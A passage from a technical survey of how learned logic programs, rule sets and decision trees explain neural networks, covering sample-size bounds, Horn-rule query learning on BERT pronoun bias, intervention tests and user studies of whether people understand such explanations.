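n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

inputs. This halves the permitted probability of luck with every test, so the total never exceeds δ. With the same ε and δ, the first test takes 74 inputs and the tenth takes 199.

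Judging a program by the examples it was learned from takes more examples than judging it by new ones, because the learner chose it from many candidates, and one of them may have fitted by luck. With a million candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000,000/δ), and the number of examples needed, n, rises from 60 to 337. A language bias that allows more candidates therefore requires a larger sample.

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of bound to trees that misclassify up to k of the training examples. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They tested it on four BERT-family language models, which had to fill in a blank with "she" or "he" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. To be 90 per cent confident of a fidelity of at least 80 per cent, the researchers needed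 124 sentences for a tree with three questions and no errors, and 277 if they allowed ten errors. The most common rule in the trees was that nurses are female.

These sentences don't demonstrate the method's value well. Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations give only 360 sentences, and six of the experiment's sixteen settings require more examples than that. Running the models on all 360 would have given the exact fidelity. The bound becomes useful when there are too many inputs to list.

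### Learning Horn rules by queries

A learner that chooses its own inputs can need far fewer of them. In 1992 Dana Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published such an algorithm for learning *Horn rules*. A Horn rule has conditions joined by "and", no negation, and at most one conclusion. A rule without a conclusion is a constraint.

The algorithm asks two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the network allows a certain combination of facts. An *equivalence query* asks whether the current rules are correct and, if they aren't, returns a counterexample. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, adapted it to language models like the ones above. A combination counts as allowed if the model's pronoun matches the stated gender. The search might go like this:

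1. The learner starts without rules, so it treats every combination as allowed.
2. An equivalence query returns a male nurse born in Asia, for whom the model predicts "she". The learner adds a rule against this combination.
3. Another query returns a male nurse born in Europe. The two counterexamples have only "male" and "nurse" in common.
4. The learner asks the model about a male nurse with no stated birthplace. The model predicts "she" again, so the learner shortens the rule to "no one is both male and a nurse".

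If a later counterexample shows that a rule forbids something the model allows, the learner weakens the rule.

If a network with v yes-or-no features follows r Horn rules exactly, Blum and colleagues prove that learning those rules takes at most (2v + 1) · r equivalence queries and (v + 1) · r² membership queries. With 26 features and ten rules, the limits are 530 equivalence queries and 2,700 membership queries, compared with 67 million possible combinations of feature values.

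Most networks don't follow Horn rules exactly. Suppose a network accepts applicants with a high balance or a high score and rejects the rest. No Horn rule can exclude the rejected applicants without also excluding some whom the network accepts, though a program with negation as failure can do it in one line, `reject :- not high_balance, not high_score`. On such a network, the 1992 algorithm may run forever. The version by Blum and colleagues records the troublesome combinations separately and always stops. It returns the *Horn envelope*, the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for the network. Together, these rules may still allow combinations that the network rejects.

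If there are many such combinations, the search can take exponential time, and this is hard to avoid. Blum and colleagues proved that a fast method for learning every Horn envelope would also give a fast method for learning arbitrary propositional formulas, which researchers consider hard.

The proofs also assume perfect answers to the equivalence queries, which for a network would generally require checking every input. Blum and colleagues used random samples instead and stopped after 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries. Ozaki and colleagues point out that stopping early removes the probabilistic guarantee that sampling could have provided.

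With 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. Four of them exclude female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers, and the fifth excludes male nurses. A run took between 12 and 16 hours, but the vocabulary, including unknown values, allows only 660 different sentences. Judging by the times that Ozaki and colleagues report, listing and running them all would take minutes. The rules also present tendencies as absolute. For one nurse born in Europe, a model gave "she" a probability of 0.79 and "he" 0.07, but the rule is "no nurse is male".

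### Tests by intervention

An intervention changes something and checks whether the result matches the explanation's prediction. For a program about input features, we can change one feature of each applicant, rerun the program and the network, and count how often their outputs change in the same way. If we raise John's balance to $65,000, the network's output changes from rejection to acceptance but the program's does not, so the test reveals the wrong advice that measuring ordinary fidelity did not.

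An exact surrogate, such as the program with 551 loan rules, passes every test of this kind because it matches the network on every input, including changed applicants. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out whether it computes its outputs the same way the surrogate does.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* does this for models that receive a table of labelled rows and classify new ones. For the model TabPFNv2, the proposed rule is a vote. Each labelled row votes for its own class, with a weight equal to the attention it receives in the ninth layer. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the model's final internal representations of the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest. A rule counts as faithful if it meets four criteria:

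- Its probabilities for the classes have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- Its predicted classes agree with the model's with a kappa of at least 0.8.
- It still holds after an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule.

The learned program in the example with 900 rejections has a kappa of 0.56, so it would fail the third criterion. The vote met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets, and the nearest-average rule met them on 43. A vote was also the best rule for a third model, Mitra, but it did not qualify because it was 4.5 points less accurate than Mitra.

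Further interventions support the rules. When the researchers made TabPFNv2's attention in the ninth layer uniform, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common class. When they applied each rule to the other model's internals, the vote lost 40 points on TabICLv2 and the nearest-average rule lost 33 on TabPFNv2. A description that merely fitted any good classifier should have worked on both. They also used the vote to predict, correctly, that changing the labels of the rows with the most attention would mislead TabPFNv2.

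*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* cautiously presents the rules as descriptions of input-output behaviour rather than claims about internal computation. Making the attention uniform shows that TabPFNv2 needs the ninth layer, but later layers may also contribute, especially when there are many classes.

Researchers can run similar tests on a logic program if its predicates refer to parts of the network, as in CoReX and NeSyFOLD. Finzel and colleagues switched off the filters named in CoReX's rules. Researchers could also keep only those filters and switch off all the others. If the network's outputs still match the program's, the named filters are enough to produce them. Changing one filter at a time could also show whether the network combines the filters in the way the rules describe.

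## Whether people understand and use the learned programs

A program can match a network on every input and still be useless to the person who has to read it. Researchers who extract rules often judge readability by counting. *NN2Rules* (2022), which turns a network into a list of rules, measures comprehensibility by the number of rules for the positive class. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves sets of rules to imitate a network, treats more concise sets as more explainable. But "understandable" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test:

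| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The program is short | Count its rules or atoms |
| People can apply it | Give people the program and new cases, and check whether they reach the program's conclusions |
| People can predict the network from it | Ask people for the network's output on new cases, with and without the program |
| People decide better with it | Let people make the actual decision with and without the program, and compare the results |

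One of these claims can be true when another is false. The program with 551 loan rules is very long, but anyone can apply it by looking up the applicant's score and comparing one number. The two-rule program is also easy to apply, but a reader who applies it perfectly will wrongly predict that the network rejects an applicant with $50,000 and a score of 800.

### Applying a learned definition

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form, as every ILP system does. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people so well that they outperform others who have studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this last grade makes explanation testable by experiment.

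*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the first such test. It defines a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as their average accuracy in classifying new cases after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again.

In their first experiment, 78 students who had taken a Prolog course answered seven questions about each of four family relations. The programs called the relation `p`, so the students had to work out its meaning. Here is one version of "ancestor", with other variable names:

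```
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,B).
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,C), p(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The predicate `p1`, which means "parent", is an *invented predicate*, one that the background knowledge doesn't contain. It shortens the program for "great-grandparent" from 32 atoms to eight, because the program no longer has to list all eight combinations of fathers and mothers.

Length was a poor guide to difficulty. The students averaged about 6.2 correct answers out of seven for "great-grandparent", although roughly half of them saw the 32-atom version. For "ancestor", which has at most ten atoms, they averaged about 4.2. The second rule of "ancestor" is recursive, which programmers often find hard. Every student also saw "ancestor" last, so fatigue may have lowered the scores too. Shortening "great-grandparent" with the invented predicate helped only when the other predicates also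 had meaningless names and the students had not yet tried to name the relation, and that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Familiar predicate names made the programs easier to understand. Students who correctly named the "ancestor" relation answered an average of 5.75 questions correctly, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Working through the questions may also reveal the name, so this doesn't prove that finding a name helps. Asking students to name the relation first did not improve their answers.

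The second experiment tested Michie's criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised "grandparent" as a relation between invented chemicals and divided 43 students into two groups. One group first tried to find the rule from examples. Thirteen of its 22 members wrote something down, and one was right. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 of the seven questions correctly. They then read four rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. The second group, which saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, so practice alone can't explain the improvement.

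The gain is somewhat smaller than it looks. Five of the questions ask whether the relation holds between two given objects, and guessing on those would earn 2.5 points on average. The unaided students scored less than that, probably because they could answer "don't know". Students given the rules scored about two to three points more than guessing would earn, which is still a clear benefit, but they already knew Prolog.

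### When an explanation hurts

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a learned program can also make people worse at a task. They compare people who learn from examples alone with people who also get an explanation. They call the explanation beneficial if the group that gets it is more accurate, and harmful if that group is less accurate.

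Their task was the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take turns occupying nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers had found no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, partly because many adults already played well.

An ILP system called MIPlain learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its program for winning in two has two rules, which we can merge into one:

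```
win_2(Board, Next) :-
    move(Board, Next),
    number_of_pairs(Next, x, 2),
    number_of_pairs(Next, o, 0).
```

A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The program recommends a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of the two. Participants saw an English version of the program, which the researchers had adjusted by hand, rather than the code itself. They also saw pictures of the board that showed where a wrong move would lead.

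The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half received explanations during training, and the other half saw only which moves were right. The explanations helped with wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference for wins in one move. For wins in three moves, the scores of people who received them fell (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which consists of two conditions. The first concerns harm, which they expect when a program is too large to take in. They imagine the reader searching through all programs of a given length. With m rule shapes, p predicates, at most j conditions per rule and n rules, the number of programs is

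m^n · p^((1+j)n)

Four shapes, two predicates and two conditions allow 1,024 programs of two rules, about a million of four rules and 34 billion of seven. The researchers estimated the limit at two rules for the online participants and four for a group of students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe afterwards. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, so people probably learned only part of it, and learning part of a strategy can be worse than learning none of it.

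The second condition for an explanation to help is that running the program in one's head must take less work than solving the problem without it. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a person must handle at each step. The rule "make the move that wins" saves no work because people would do that anyway, but counting pairs means the player no longer has to think through the opponent's replies.

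The conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Ai and colleagues estimated the size limits from the same experiments that the limits are meant to explain. They also describe the harm as a fall in the group's own scores, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with people who taught themselves. The student sample had only nine people to compare, and two of them had no explanations.

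If a program is hard to understand because of its size, teaching it in pieces may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, report that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. An auditor could similarly learn what each invented predicate means before reading the rules that use it.

### Predicting a network from its program

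In these experiments, the program was a correct description of a family relation or a game, and the researchers checked people's answers against the task itself. No trained network was involved. When a program describes a network, the reader's mistakes combine with the program's. Suppose a program agrees with a network on 94 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and a reader applies the program correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the network correctly in

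0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852

or about 85 per cent of cases. (The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel.)

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways researchers test this ability. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the original output, and they predict the model's output after the input is changed. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares decision-tree and feature-weight explanations, separates agreement with the AI from agreement with the explanation. For example, someone who reads the two loan rules and expects John to be rejected again with a balance of $65,000 agrees with the program but not with the network.

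People can also predict many decisions without any explanation. For example, most would guess that a bank rejects an applicant with no savings and a terrible credit score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) therefore uses a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition helps, and calls predicting the AI's decisions "a minimal requirement". With real loan data, a control group that doesn't see the program would account for what people can already predict.

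Trepan Reloaded, by Confalonieri and colleagues, explains a neural network with a decision tree, so it comes closer to the question than the ILP experiments do. It builds the tree using an ontology, a structured description of the concepts in a field. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), explanations in a user study were easier to understand when their structure resembled the way people think about the data. But understanding the tree is only part of predicting what the network will do, and the result is about trees, which lack the relations and exceptions of logic programs.

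Evidence from language models suggests when a learned program would help people with prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its earlier answer. In the cases examined closely, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, and persuasive but irrelevant explanations could distract people. A learned program states its criteria explicitly, but it could mislead readers in the same way if it omits a feature the network uses.

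### Decisions, trust and preference

*Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains* reports an experiment that measured both understanding and decisions. Its 190 participants classified grave sites in an invented archaeological domain with the help of a machine-learning system. The researchers varied whether participants received verbal explanations and whether they received information about the system's errors. Explanations increased participants' understanding of the factors behind the classifications, the joint performance of person and system on new cases, and trust in the system.

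*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions* studied people working with concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a class. Letting people correct the concepts often increased their trust, but sometimes that trust was misplaced. A trial of learned programs should therefore include cases where the network is wrong and count how often people still accept its answer.

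People's preferences are even weaker evidence of understanding. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) explains a relational concept with a *near miss*, an example that almost belongs to it. For a teapot that faces right, a near miss might be one with the spout on the left. The method also changes the learned rule to cover the near miss instead of the original example, so the reader can see which condition matters. The experiment compared people's preferences for rules, examples and near misses, so it doesn't show which would best help someone classify a new teapot.

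### What makes answer set programs hard to read

The programs in the family and Island Game experiments contain no weak constraints or negation as failure, so the results provide little evidence about whether people understand either. With negation as failure, readers may forget that `not barred(X)` also holds when the applicant's credit score is missing.

Exceptions to exceptions are harder, because each one reverses the effect of the one before:

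```
reject(X) :- low_balance(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)    :- high_score(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X)    :- recent_default(X).
```

Does a recent default lead to rejection? It does only for applicants with a low balance and a high score. With a low balance and no high score, the program rejects them anyway, and without a low balance it never does. Two rules have the same effect:

```
reject(X) :- low_balance(X), not high_score(X).
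reject(X) :- low_balance(X), recent_default(X).
```

This version has six atoms instead of eight and no invented predicates with meaningless names. Someone who gets a program from FOLD could try rewriting it this way before showing it to anyone, though the flat version may be much longer if there are many exceptions.

Rules are also harder to understand when their order matters. In a *decision list*, each rule applies only if none of the rules above it did, whereas each rule in a *decision set* can be read alone. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in which people answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about decision lists. When people described a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate with sets as with lists. Readers have to follow a similar order with priority levels in weak constraints,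 since a lower level matters only after a tie on every higher one.

The five-level recipe program of Fossemò and colleagues, which has dairy in first courses at the top level and vegetables at the bottom, shows what can go wrong. They summarise it by saying that vegetables, meat and difficulty tend to increase preference, while the program penalises "stewing and dairies in first-course recipes". Now compare two dishes:

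| | Pasta, a first course | Stewed cheese dish, a second course |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 1 | 6 |
| Stewing | 0 | 5 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 2 |
| Meat | 3 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 4 | 0 |

A reader of the summary would probably choose the pasta, which has more meat and vegetables, less dairy and no stewing, but the program ranks the cheese dish higher. It counts dairy only in first courses, so at level 5 the pasta has a penalty of 1 and the cheese dish has a penalty of 0, which decides the comparison. Even a little parmesan puts a first course behind every second course in the collection. The summary also leaves unclear whether stewing counts only in first courses, while the program penalises it in all dishes.

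### Translation into ordinary language

A template can avoid both problems. It sorts the constraints by level, starting with the highest, and joins them with "if they tie":

1. Give each first course a penalty equal to its amount of dairy, and every other dish a penalty of zero. Prefer the dish with the lower penalty.
2. If they tie, prefer the dish with less stewing.
3. If they still tie, prefer the more difficult dish, then the one with more meat, then the one with more vegetables.

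The result is clumsy, but it explains how the levels work, so readers don't need to know this beforehand. Fossemò and colleagues plan to translate their programs automatically, with a purpose-built parser or a language model, so that ordinary users can judge the programs.

A language model writes more fluently than a template but can change the meaning. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programs for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best first test divides the possible faults most evenly. An ILP system learned this strategy, two language models trained on code paraphrased the programs, and a third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the paraphrases into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini then rated the explanations, and the researchers chose from the top quarter by hand.

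Of the 144 participants in the trial, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read short texts by experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

Ai and colleagues also analysed the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those given the expert texts scored about one standard deviation higher than both other groups. Ai and colleagues suggest that the models' texts were too long for the difficulty of the task, which is consistent with the cognitive window. But they divided the participants in several ways after the main comparison had shown no effect, so the result needs to be tested in a new trial.

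The judge models' ratings did not show which explanations helped people. The models rated the generated explanations higher than the handwritten templates from earlier experiments, including those for the Island Game. They also gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation that was wrong. Its method was to count the gates before and after each test point, which works for a single chain of gates but not for circuits with branches. The most common error, as in this case, was to describe a plausible method that differs from the learned program. Other explanations named the right steps but did not describe how to carry them out.

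One explanation the researchers chose for the trial also seems to be wrong. In these circuits, a gate passes on current only if all its inputs have power. So if the bulb lights when someone supplies power at point C, every gate between C and the bulb must be working. But the explanation lists gates that get power from both C and another source as possibly faulty, whatever the test result. Some participants may have learned a wrong rule from it, so we can't tell from the trial whether an accurate translation would have helped.

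The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but each translation still needs checking. One way is to give only the text to someone who hasn't seen the program and ask what the program would choose in cases where a likely misreading gives a different answer, such as the pasta and the cheese dish.
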